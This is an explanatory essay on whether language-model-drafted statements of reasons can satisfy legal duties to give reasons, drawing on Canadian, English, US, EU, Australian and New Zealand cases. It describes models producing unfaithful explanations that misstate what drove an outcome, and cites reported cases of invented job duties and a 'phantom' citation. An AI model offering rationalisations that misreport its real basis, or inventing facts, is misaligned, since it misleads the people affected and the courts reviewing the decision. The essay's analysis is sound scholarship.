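# Decisions that must be justified: can AI-generated reasons satisfy a duty to give reasons?

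## What a duty to give reasons is, and who owes one

A duty to give reasons is a legal or professional obligation to explain why a decision was made, to a standard that others can check. Judges owe one when they decide a case, and so do many public officials when they refuse a permit, a benefit or a visa. Doctors and auditors have similar duties. A statement of reasons is the written justification sent out with a decision or kept on file. A decision can be overturned because this statement is missing or inadequate, even if the outcome might have been acceptable. Large language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, can now write fluent statements of reasons in all these fields. Whether such statements satisfy the duty is unsettled, and much of the answer depends on what reasons are for.

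### One refusal, with and without reasons

Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, came to Canada as a visitor in 1981 and stayed, working illegally as a live-in domestic worker for eleven years. She had four children there. After the youngest was born in 1992, she suffered post-partum psychosis and doctors diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. That December the authorities ordered her deportation. People normally have to apply for Canadian permanent residence from abroad, but in 1993 Baker asked for an exemption on humanitarian grounds, enclosing letters from her doctor and a social worker. In April 1994 an immigration officer replied, without giving reasons, that the humanitarian grounds were insufficient.

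A bare refusal like that is very hard to challenge. Baker applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful without remaking the decision itself. The first judge held that the officer had no duty to give reasons, and said she would assume he had acted in good faith and on correct principles unless there was evidence to the contrary.

But Baker's lawyer had asked for an explanation and received the notes of a junior officer whose recommendation the senior officer had used. The junior officer called the case a "catastrophy", put the number of Baker's children in capital letters, predicted that she would strain the welfare system for probably the rest of her life, and warned of bad publicity. The first judge found no appearance of bias in the notes' language. She thought the views in them unimportant because their author had not made the decision.

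In *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a decision this important to a person's life required a written explanation. The court accepted the junior officer's notes as that explanation, so the government had met its duty to give reasons. The government still lost because the notes would lead a reasonable reader to suspect bias, particularly as their prediction that Baker would rely on welfare contradicted a psychiatrist's letter saying she could stay well with treatment. The officer had also paid too little attention to the interests of her children.

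The judge required no reasons and upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court had the same notes on file, but it required reasons, treated the notes as those reasons, and overturned the refusal. The notes were useful to the court largely because their author was writing for a colleague. A polished letter to Baker's lawyer would probably have left out the capitals and the remark about publicity, leaving the judges much less to go on.

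### What reasons are for

In *Baker*, the Supreme Court of Canada collected the usual arguments for requiring officials to give reasons. Writing reasons forces an official to set out the issues and think them through. Reasons also show the person affected that somebody considered the case, help that person judge whether an appeal is worth the money, and give a reviewing court something to review. The court was careful about the first benefit, saying that the process of writing "may be a guarantee of a better decision". It relied on legal scholarship and an earlier judgment, and cited no measurement of whether decisions improve.

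Reasons also guide later cases. This matters a lot in planning law, where a developer who is refused permission wants to know whether a smaller scheme would pass, and neighbours whose objections failed want to know what the council will allow next time.

These purposes do not all depend on who wrote the text. A developer can use an accurate decision letter to plan the next application, whatever its origin. But if the discipline of writing reasons comes from the effort, an official who gets the text from elsewhere misses that benefit. It is less clear how far court review depends on authorship. Judges look for mistakes in how a decision was made, and a text unconnected to that process can hide them.

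The need to find mistakes was central to the leading English case, *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993, available free on BAILII). A murderer in England received a mandatory life sentence, and the Home Secretary, a government minister, then took advice from the judges and decided how many years the prisoner had to serve as punishment. The prisoner learned only the date of a first review.

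Lord Mustill, giving the leading speech in the House of Lords, accepted that English law had no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but held that fairness could imply one and did so here. Every other prisoner heard the reasons for a sentence, but for these prisoners, he said, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." Without the minister's reasoning, they had virtually no way to tell whether the decision contained an error that a court could correct.

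Lord Mustill rejected the argument of the minister's lawyers that the prisoner knew the facts of the crime and could work out the rest. The prisoner knew what material was before the court, he replied, but not what the judge and the minister had made of it. Figures from sample periods between 1984 and 1988 supported him, since the Home Secretary had set a longer term than the trial judge recommended in between 30 and 60 per cent of cases. A list of what went into a decision, including a list of the data fed to a computer, is therefore no substitute for a statement of reasons.

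### How good the reasons must be

*Doody* settles when English law implies a duty. Lawyers turn to the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004) for how good the reasons must be. Mrs Porter, a Romany woman, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on her own land, in a protected Green Belt area and in breach of planning control. A planning inspector let her stay and gave brief reasons: her status as a gypsy, her serious illness, and the lack of any other site. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission because it wanted "a much fuller analysis", but the House of Lords restored it.

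English courts still use Lord Brown's summary of the law in that case as their test. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decider reached that decision and what they concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be short and need not address every point. They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decider made a legal error, such as misunderstanding a policy, but courts will not readily infer an error. A challenger must also show that the poor reasons caused real prejudice. Lord Brown accepted that not everyone would have let Mrs Porter stay, but he found "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

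This test is deliberately forgiving. Lord Brown quoted an earlier warning from Lord Bridge, who did not want the courts to end up testing officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". Lord Bridge was worried about sound decisions explained in clumsy prose. A language model makes it easy to produce the opposite, a weak decision explained in excellent prose, and a court that is slow to infer error will probably not scrutinise it closely.

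A decision can fail the test when the gap in its reasons is obvious. The UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) concerned a plan for 521 homes and a 90-apartment retirement village, most of them in a protected landscape near Dover. The council's professional planners recommended cutting the number of homes to 365 in a report of about 135 pages. The elected committee approved all 521 after a single evening meeting and issued no statement of reasons.

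The council pointed to the minutes, which recorded the views of three members. The judges doubted that three members spoke for the majority, and found serious gaps even if they did. For instance, the minutes recorded a claim that screening could minimise the damage to the landscape. The planners had advised that screening would be largely ineffective, and nobody had explained the disagreement. If the committee had followed its planners' advice, the court would ordinarily have inferred that it adopted their reasons. *Baker* and *Dover* therefore both allow for reasons written by someone other than the decider, at least when the writer is a human subordinate working on the same case.

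American courts put more weight on which reasons the agency actually relied on. The two Supreme Court decisions in *SEC v. Chenery* show this, because the agency reached the same result both times and only its reasons changed. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, refused to let those shares convert into stock in the new company on the same terms as everyone else's. It relied on rules it believed courts had set for people in positions of trust. In 1943 the Court held that the precedents established no such rule. The Commission's lawyers offered better arguments, drawn from its experience of the industry, but the Court would not consider them because it could judge the order only on the grounds the Commission itself had invoked. The Commission then reconsidered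 the case and reached the same result on the grounds its lawyers had argued, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added a test of the quality of an agency's reasons. The federal road safety agency had required cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It then dropped the whole requirement because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The industry's lawyers offered explanations in court, but the Court refused to accept reasons that the agency itself had not given.

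Canada has moved closer to that position. *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a Supreme Court of Canada case, concerned an official's decision to cancel the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The majority wrote that officials must work within a culture of justification, and that a court should ask whether the decision as a whole is "transparent, intelligible and justified". Judges are to review the decision the official actually made, including the justification offered for it, and leave aside what they would have decided themselves. If the official's own reasons do not justify the outcome, it is not enough that someone could have justified it.

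The duty to give reasons is part of the European Union's founding texts. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, including legislation and individual decisions. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's obligation to give reasons part of a right to good administration. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that an institution must explain its reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can understand the measure and the Court can review it, but need not cover every relevant point of fact and law. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on the use of AI by EU bodies, treats the duty as designed to help people challenge measures and courts review them. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point for a partly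 automated administration but leaves some questions open.

### What happens when reasons fail

Sometimes an official gives no reasons, as in Baker's letter. More often, the reasons miss the point on which the case turned, or the evidence contradicts them. Clear reasons can also reveal that the official took account of something irrelevant. Other reasons are composed only after the outcome is fixed, which lawyers call post hoc rationalisation. The US Supreme Court was hostile to such reasons in *Chenery* and *State Farm* because a lawyer defending a decision will look for the best argument available, whether or not it played any part in the decision.

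The normal remedy is to quash the decision and send it back. The official may then reach the same result again, according to *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary of *Vavilov* by Supreme Court of Canada staff. The Commission did so in *Chenery*. Occasionally a court decides the matter itself. In *Vavilov* the judges saw no purpose in sending the decision back, and the man kept his citizenship. In the EU, inadequate reasons are a ground for annulling the act.

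A milder remedy is to let the decision stand and order the body to supply the missing reasons. The English Court of Appeal did this in 2003 in *Richardson*, a planning case. Dover's council asked for a similar order, but the UK Supreme Court refused. It considered reasons an intrinsic part of the procedure, and the council had not tried to write them in the years since it granted permission. The judges took this as a sign that the committee's reasoning would be hard to reconstruct from the minutes. A language model could produce a plausible reconstruction from those minutes in seconds, which gives courts grounds to be more suspicious of late reasons than before.

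### Decisions that need no reasons

Many decisions carry no such duty. The best-known refusal to create one is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986). Osmond, a public servant, had appealed unsuccessfully over a promotion, and the board would not tell him why he had lost. The court held that the common law, which judges develop case by case, imposed no general duty to give reasons, and that any change was for parliament to make. Chief Justice Gibbs worried about cost, delay and the burden on officials. He also feared that a duty might "induce a lack of candour", with officials writing what would survive a challenge and keeping their actual thinking to themselves. In *Baker*, the Canadian judges thought flexibility would meet these concerns, since the burden is light if rough notes can count as reasons. Flexibility addresses cost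 better than candour, because an official who knows that a court will read the notes can tidy them up.

Legislation fills many of the gaps, sometimes unevenly. English councils must give full reasons for refusing planning permission, because the applicant can appeal. They had to give a summary of their reasons for granting it only from 2003 until 2013, when the government repealed the rule because it considered it burdensome and unnecessary.

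Parliament can remove the duty. The British Nationality Act 1981 excused the Home Secretary from giving reasons for refusing citizenship. When Mohamed Al Fayed and his brother challenged their refusals, the Court of Appeal held that the minister still had to act fairly, which could mean giving applicants some information even though no reasons were due (Magrath, 1996, *Minister acted unfairly towards the Fayeds*). The government later dropped its appeal and decided to give reasons for citizenship refusals from then on, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament.

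### Four fields compared

Most of the law described so far comes from public administration. Judges owe reasons too, and English appeal courts can ask a trial judge to expand on a thinly reasoned judgment before deciding whether to overturn it. The table compares these two fields with medicine and auditing. Details differ from country to country.

| Field | Who owes reasons | To whom | In what form | Who checks them | What follows if they fail |
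|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges and tribunal members | The parties and the public | A reasoned judgment, spoken or written | An appeal court | The appeal court seeks fuller reasons or sets the decision aside; a foreign court may refuse to recognise it |
| Public administration | The minister, official or committee with the power to decide, where statute or fairness demands it | The person affected, and sometimes objectors and the public | A decision letter or notice, or an internal report or notes | A court on judicial review, or an appeal body | The court usually quashes the decision and sends it back |
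| Medicine | The clinician who proposes a treatment; the insurer or public payer that refuses to fund it | The patient | A conversation and an entry in the medical record; a written notice of refusal | Professional regulators, courts and insurance appeal reviewers | Damages or professional discipline; reversal of the refusal |
| Auditing | The audit firm and the partner who signs | Reviewers and inspectors with no part in the audit | Working papers on the audit file | The firm's quality reviewers and outside inspectors | Fines, bans and other sanctions |

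### How a language model writes reasons

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates from all the text so far how likely each possible next token is, selects one and adds it. Suppose an official pastes in a file like Baker's and asks for a decision with reasons. If the model writes "refused" first, it generates the reasons from a text that already contains a refusal, so they will tend to be reasons for refusing. If the official changes that word to "granted" and lets the model continue, it can produce an equally fluent case for granting. Asking for the reasons first helps somewhat, because the outcome then follows from a text that includes them, but the model's internal calculations may have favoured one outcome before the first reason appeared. In other arrangements, an official or a separate scoring system picks the outcome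 and the language model only has to justify it. Training does not reliably make a model give what researchers call a faithful explanation, meaning a correct report of what produced the output. It rewards text that resembles human writing, answers that people rate highly and answers that pass some check, and none of these has to be faithful. Human officials also decide first and find their reasons later. The model's text may also be wrong about the case, since AI systems still produce untruthful content, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*.

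There are four main views on whether AI-generated reasons can satisfy the duty. The first is that they can if the text meets the legal standard, no matter who or what drafted it. The second is that a human being must do the reasoning, because the duty is to think the case through and a finished text cannot show that anyone did. The third is that the stated reasons must be the real ones, so a statement fails if it misreports what produced the decision. The fourth is that an accountable person may adopt an AI draft by sign-off, which means approving it by name as his or her own and answering for it afterwards.

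## The view that the text of the reasons is enough, whoever drafted it

On the view that the text is enough, a refusal letter satisfies the duty to give reasons if it is clear, deals with the main points in dispute, fits the evidence and applies the right law. It makes no difference whether an experienced officer, a trainee or a language model wrote it, so anyone challenging the decision has to find a fault in the reasons themselves.

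This is close to how courts already work. A judge on judicial review has the decision, a file of evidence and the lawyers' arguments, and asks whether the decision should stand. Judges seldom ask who drafted the reasons or how long it took, and since *Vavilov* Canadian judges have started from the reasons the official actually gave. The test is also easy to apply, because the person affected already has the letter and needs no access to the department's computers.

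### Signing what others wrote

Officials and judges have long signed reasons that other people drafted. Law clerks, the young lawyers who assist judges, write the first drafts of many American judgments. In *Baker*, the reasons were a junior officer's notes.

In English law, the Carltona principle covers the most important version of this practice. It comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which the owners of a food factory challenged a wartime order requisitioning it. The power belonged to a minister, but a civil servant had considered the matter and signed the order. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so officials act in their name, and in law the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and also for giving an important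 matter to somebody too junior to handle it.

The principle that officials may take decisions under a minister's authority gives the text view only limited support. It shows that the person whose name is on a decision need not be the person who worked out its contents. But the principle lets an official take the decision as well as write it up because the official is a competent person working under the minister's authority, and software does not hold an office. If courts stretched the principle to cover software, ministers would be answering for decisions that no human had considered.

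Reasons drafted from templates are a closer precedent for AI-generated reasons than reasons drafted by civil servants, because the person who wrote a standard paragraph has never seen the case in which an officer later uses it. Danish law, for instance, accepts standard wording as long as the authority ties it to the circumstances of the particular case.

Defenders of this view can also answer the fear of bad drafts by pointing out that such drafts already fail. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reported that in November 2026 a judge of Canada's Federal Court found that a "phantom" citation undermined an adjudicator's decision to remove a man's refugee status. A fault of that kind counts against a decision whether a person or an AI introduced it.

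### One standard for people and machines

Some legal scholars argue that the existing rules on giving reasons are good enough for machines, and a comparison of European countries gives them a fair amount of support. Danish authorities must explain the whole decision. German authorities must set out the essential facts and law behind any written decision. French constitutional law imposes no general duty, but a 1979 statute and a 2016 code require written reasons for many administrative decisions. The UK Parliament has often created a duty to give reasons for particular kinds of decision. EU law requires a statement of the considerations of fact and law that determined the outcome.

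None of these legal systems requires an account of what happened inside the official's brain. In Denmark, a parent can claim compensation for earnings lost while caring for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". If the municipality refuses, the parent needs to know why the child's illness does not count as serious, which means knowing what symptoms or diagnosis the caseworker considered and how they compare with the illnesses that qualify. A scan of the caseworker's brain or a printout of an AI system's numerical weights would not help, because neither would connect the child's illness to the words of the statute.

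On this argument, the law requires a legal explanation, not a causal explanation of how the output arose. Keeping one standard for everybody also has practical attractions. The authority stays responsible for the decision however it produced it, the parent can question it in ordinary language, and developers have to build systems that meet the standard instead of lobbying for an easier one. The same scholars have proposed a procedure that applies this view almost literally. A caseworker and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official finalises the more convincing draft without knowing which is which.

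The comparison with the brain, though, leaves out what the official took into account, which comes between the neurons and the decision letter. Courts care about this a great deal, and the court decided *Baker* on that basis. Danish law also requires an explanation to give the grounds for the decision correctly, and nobody can check that by reading the explanation alone.

### When a model's draft could satisfy the duty

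Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, examines the question under German and EU administrative law. Pesch imagines a building authority that enters a permit application into a system and receives a complete draft decision with reasons. The official in charge may issue the draft, amend it or write an entirely different decision.

The draft must first be legally sound. It must take account of all the relevant facts, avoid contradicting itself and treat similar cases alike. If an authority's system grants a permit and then refuses it on the same file, that inconsistency is a problem regardless of the reasons given. Pesch suggests testing for bias by changing one detail, such as replacing a German name with an Arabic one, to see whether the outcome changes.

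Pesch concludes that an authority does not meet its duty to give reasons if it issues a model's text without meaningful human involvement, even when the text gives a legally correct ground. Reasons are supposed to let people understand the decision and assess whether it was lawful, but Pesch holds that the reasons in a model's text always differ from whatever led the model to produce it. For example, a model trained on old files might refuse a permit because the authority had often refused people from the same street, and still give a legally correct ground.

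An official who checks the draft, however, adopts its reasons, even if the official then issues it word for word. The reasons then become a person's reasons for a decision that a person took, and how the model works explains only why the decision came faster. Pesch sees an advantage in such drafts over a bare recommendation or risk score, because an official can compare a written argument with the file and the law line by line.

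But this condition concerns what the official did, and the finished letter looks the same whether or not the official met it. Pesch accepts that it will be hard in practice to tell a decision that an official checked from one that the model in effect took alone. Convincing drafts may also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. So Pesch supports judging the reasons by their text only once somebody has really adopted them, and a court cannot tell from the text whether anybody has.

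### The Chinook cases

Canadian judges have come closer to the pure form of the view, in disputes over a program called Chinook. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, developed it in 2018 to handle growing numbers of applications from visitors, students and temporary workers. It sets out each applicant's details in Microsoft Excel columns, and one module offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can tailor to the case. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), Chinook does not use AI. The cases therefore apply to language models only by analogy, but the ready-made reasons make the analogy reasonably close.

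Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted a work permit to start a business in Canada installing and servicing lifts and escalators. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused him in March 2022 and recorded specific objections. Haghshenas had forecast a first-year profit of over $540,000 with no evidence of any clients or contracts, had budgeted for an office but not a warehouse, and had not shown that the company would qualify as a licensed contractor. The officer was also not satisfied that he would leave Canada when the permit ran out.

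In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook was AI of doubtful reliability, and that no decision made with it could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which is more than the department concedes, but he still found the point irrelevant. An officer had made the decision, and the court had to decide whether it was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI had helped produce it. He wrote that any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

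Haghshenas lost on the evidence in the record. The judge agreed that the profit forecast was speculative and left the rest of the business plan to the officer's judgement. He thought Haghshenas might be right to dispute the officer's criticism that the salary proposed for an engineer was below the provincial average, but did not think this affected the result.

Fatemah Mehrara did better. She had trained in chemical engineering and run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it. Royal Roads University in Canada accepted her for a master's degree in management, and she applied for a study permit, planning to bring her son and leave her spouse in Iran. An officer refused the application, thinking that travelling with a child weakened her ties to home and not seeing how the course was a logical step in her career. According to the file notes, the officer had processed it with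 the help of Chinook.

Mehrara's lawyers challenged the Chinook software on several grounds in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a Federal Court case. They argued that Chinook had constrained the officer's judgement, and they calculated how little time the officer could have spent on the file. They said the court's record was incomplete because the department had not kept the working notes and spreadsheets that Chinook produces. They also asked the court to drop, in every Chinook case, the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the department's use of automation, provided a supporting affidavit that was 1,105 pages long, including exhibits.

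Justice Battista rejected almost all of this. He called the claims about the officer's judgement speculative, kept the presumption, and held that the missing material had no bearing on the error Mehrara alleged. He wrote that working notes might be evidence of an officer's thoughts, but that thoughts are at best marginally relevant when a court is reviewing reasons.

She won because of what the reasons left out. The officer had not explained why bringing one close relative and leaving another behind would make Mehrara less likely to go home, and had found her plans illogical without dealing with a detailed study plan that explained how the course would help her run a business. The presumption did not defeat her case, because Battista thought it should be easy to rebut for important evidence, which the reasons either deal with or do not. He sent the applications to a different officer.

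The two results fit the text view well. Both judges set the software aside and compared the reasons with the evidence, and the stronger case won. *Baker* is an awkward contrast, because the government lost that case over rough notes. Battista distinguished such notes from Chinook's working notes, which officers make before reaching a decision and later replace with their reasons. The distinction is legally fair, but the department deletes Chinook's material daily, so a working note as revealing as the one in Baker's file could be deleted before any lawyer asked for it.

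### The job duties Kémy Adé never had

In February 2026 the same department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, who was working as a researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University. The department's stated reason was a mismatch between the work she did and the Canadian experience she had claimed. The duties in the letter included wiring and assembling control circuits and building robot panels, work Adé had never done or claimed to have done. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column, retells the story from the *Toronto Star*.

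The letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application and said that an officer had verified all the generated content. It also said that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the *Star*'s report as quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset. The newspaper believed this was the first refusal in which the department had acknowledged using generative AI. In a 2025 briefing note, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the department had said it did not allow such tools to support decisions on applications.

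Adé's lawyer wanted to know how any human being could have read that description and thought it matched his client. He asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

Part of this case is easy to resolve on the text view. The reasons contradicted the evidence, so a court could have set the refusal aside without considering the use of AI. But Adé caught the mistake because it was about her own job. She would have had far more trouble with a letter that described her research correctly but understated the strength of a reference. The errors applicants can find by reading are the crude ones, and better models will probably make those rarer.

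The department's assurance about verification is harder to reconcile with this view. Either the officer never compared the generated text with the file, or the officer did and missed that the text had turned an immunologist into an electrician. If only the text matters, it makes no difference which happened, because the letter is inadequate either way. But reasons are also supposed to show people that somebody has considered their case, and the department's written assurance of this turned out to be very weak evidence for it.

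### Proving what the software did

Adé at least knew that AI had played some part. Applicants often do not know what software did with their files, yet to rely on its use in a challenge they must show that it mattered. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* draws this rule from *Raja*, a Chinook case of 2023. In the Federal Court's *Pjetracaj v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), an Albanian man who had wanted to visit his son argued that the officer had handed the decision over to Chinook, and that the mere use of Chinook should cancel the presumption that the officer had considered the evidence. Torkin Manes, a Toronto law firm, thinks the case may signal a new standard, under which applicants would need clear evidence of AI's role.

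Such evidence is hard to get, as Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability*, and Mehrara's case shows why. A court will order the department to produce only documents relevant to the claim as the applicant has framed it. An applicant who does not know what the software did cannot allege a specific error in it, and without such an allegation the software's records look irrelevant. The department may have deleted them by then anyway. Judges have known about the missing spreadsheets since at least *Ocran* in 2022, when the court dismissed the case on other grounds and left the issue open, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*. After *Mehrara*, a person is entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology, according to *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal scholar Paul Daly's blog, Administrative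 Law Matters.

Defenders of the text view can reply that nobody needs to prove what the software did. Mehrara won without establishing anything about Chinook, and Karas finds that broad attacks on automation have generally failed while attacks on specific defects in the reasons have done better. Attacking the reasons is therefore a good strategy for litigants, but it does not help when software has influenced an officer and left no trace in the letter. Battista described how this might happen. Another of the department's tools scans applications for patterns associated with past problems such as misrepresentation, and can pass what it finds to Chinook as "risk indicators". Mehrara's file had none, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. If a file did have a risk indicator, an officer could refuse the applicant in the usual language about weak ties to home without mentioning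 the indicator.

Disclosure notices are the mildest remedy, and Adé's letter had one, but her lawyer still wanted to see what the officer had seen. A more useful notice would state what the system did and which documents it used, so the applicant would know where to look for a mistake.

If the department logged what went into the system, what came out and what the officer changed, the lawyer would have something to examine. Battista worried that judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to read officers' passing thoughts, but a department can keep records without filing them in every case. He ended his judgment by remarking that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly in cases with risk indicators, because the demand for justification would be hollow without a basic understanding of how officials exercise their power. *Fair process* (2025), a study of the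 department's automated systems, goes further by calling for transparency and clear rules set in advance. It also questions whether attention to process comes at the expense of substance. No longer waiting for the department, Tao and one of Mehrara's lawyers helped to launch an organisation in February 2026 to monitor its tools (Mach, 2026, *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*).

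A more drastic remedy is to shift the burden to the department, which would have to show that software did no harm in any file it handled. This would be a heavy obligation if it applied to every Chinook case, and the department might well meet it with a standard affidavit. Mehrara's lawyers complained that the officer's affidavit closely resembled one from another officer in a similar case. It is easier to defend a narrower shift, in which the department bears the risk of being unable to show what was in the records if it chose to destroy them. Battista quoted a warning from another judge, David Stratas, that officials who improperly withhold the material behind a decision may end up shielding it from review.

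### Who answers for an automated record

In a New Zealand case, Allan Yorston asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his criminal convictions, which software compiles from the courts' case management system. The report gave the dates of his sentences as the dates of his convictions. Yorston believed that somebody had falsified it maliciously. The ministry traced the error to software that changed the conviction date once a judge had passed sentence, and it sent him a new report without the conviction date column. The High Court held that it had no power to review the matter, because producing such a report was "essentially mechanical".

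The Court of Appeal of New Zealand disagreed in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). The ministry had adopted and ran the system, and police and judges relied on its data every day, including for sentencing. Producing a report was therefore an exercise of executive power that "must be amenable to review", and the ministry had ultimate responsibility for the report's accuracy. The court did not decide how far review should go. It dismissed the appeal because the ministry had already corrected the errors, and in July the Supreme Court of New Zealand declined to hear a further appeal in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026).

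The case involved ordinary software, a conviction report is not a statement of reasons, and remarks in an appeal with nothing left to decide carry limited weight. Still, the ruling lightens the burden of proof in one respect. Yorston's mistaken explanation of how the date errors arose did not matter, because the ministry had to answer for them regardless. However, he could see that the dates were wrong, just as Adé could see that she was not an electrician.

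The Court of Appeal was more troubled by the question of why a single system had put errors into two different kinds of report, which nobody could answer by reading the reports. The government's lawyer could not tell the judges why. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*, a law firm's note on the case, predicts that future challenges will focus less on individual outputs and more on how agencies design, test and correct their systems. It advises agencies to keep records of each system's logic, data sources, updates and known limitations, so they can explain an output if somebody challenges it.

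## The view that a human being must do the reasoning

If a human being must do the reasoning, an official who signs a refusal without having thought about the case has not met the duty to give reasons, even if the refusal is accurate, well argued and legally sound. On this view, the duty is to consider what the applicant has said and reach a conclusion about it, and the letter is only evidence that somebody did so.

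Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues directly for this view in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*. He wrote the essay in November 2025 as a response to *Combatting the Code*, Yee-Fui Ng's book about automated decisions in government.

### Pasquale's argument

Pasquale starts from the idea that to be accountable is to give an account. When the state refuses someone a benefit, it owes that person an explanation of how it got from the known facts to the refusal, and a system that works on probabilities may leave gaps in that explanation. Some decisions are simple enough to need little explanation. If a camera films a driver going through a red light, a short computer-generated description will do. Software can also handle applications for fishing licences, if rejected applicants can appeal to a person fairly soon. Pasquale thinks cases with such low stakes and simple rules are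 relatively rare. According to Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, legislation in Spanish regions such as Catalonia and Andalusia suggests a different test, under which an authority may fully automate a decision only if it involves no discretion.

Officials must give reasons for most other decisions when they make them. That requirement used to keep a person involved, which disappointed people who hoped automation would save money. Language models can now supply the reasons, and Nevada has planned to have one draft rulings on unemployment benefits for human referees to sign. One safeguard would be to make the referee check every fact in the draft. Pasquale thinks this overlooks the role of human thought in settling a dispute legitimately. A referee could verify every date and payment without considering whether the claimant's argument had merit.

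Pasquale gives two reasons why judges' long reliance on law clerks does not justify relying on a model. First, a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has some experience of, while a model only predicts the next token. A judgment should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, and software has no felt experience from which to understand how losing would affect someone. Second, the comparison is irrelevant because the law requires the decision-maker to engage with what the parties submitted, so a clerk's summary would not be enough either.

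The answer about experience is the weaker one. Calling a model a next-token predictor describes how it produces text but does not show whether the text is good. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, conclude from existing tests that models' output can show all the signs of what lawyers usually call legal reasoning. This does not refute Pasquale's point about empathy, but a clerk fresh from law school may also know nothing about living on disability benefit beyond what is in the file. The answer about the decision-maker's own engagement is stronger because better models will not weaken it, though it does depend on the law requiring that engagement.

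### The duty to consider

Australian courts have stated the requirement most clearly. In 1994 Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned the building of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Ngarrindjeri women had objected that the area was sacred, for reasons their tradition did not allow them to reveal to men. They set out those reasons in sealed envelopes that only women were to read. Tickner respected this restriction and relied on a female adviser's account of the contents.

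The statute required the minister to consider the representations himself, and in *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) the Federal Court of Australia held that he had not. Justice Burchett accepted that a minister could have help finding out what the documents said, but the minister then had to know their contents and evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel held that "A mere summary of them cannot suffice", because a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the material. The court applied the duty so strictly that the women lost the ban because the minister had respected their wishes.

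In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the court applied the same duty to a minister who had personally cancelled two men's visas. The evidence showed that he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases combined. The papers were more than 700 pages long, so he would have had to read about 16 pages a minute to finish them. The court inferred that he could not have given the cases proper consideration and set the cancellations aside. Mehrara's lawyers tried a similar argument in Canada, but they had only an estimate of the officer's time.

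Pasquale thinks ministers must consider for themselves the arguments that might decide the case, but does not expect them to read every page of such a file. If there are too many cases for that, Pasquale would have more ministers appointed or have Parliament give the power to more people.

The leading American authority is an older case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936). In the early 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had done so without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments. The Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this were true. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person deciding had to consider and appraise it. Pasquale finds a hint of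 the same duty in *State Farm*, where the Court required an agency to "articulate" an explanation. That reading seems strained, since an agency can articulate an explanation that nobody there has thought through.

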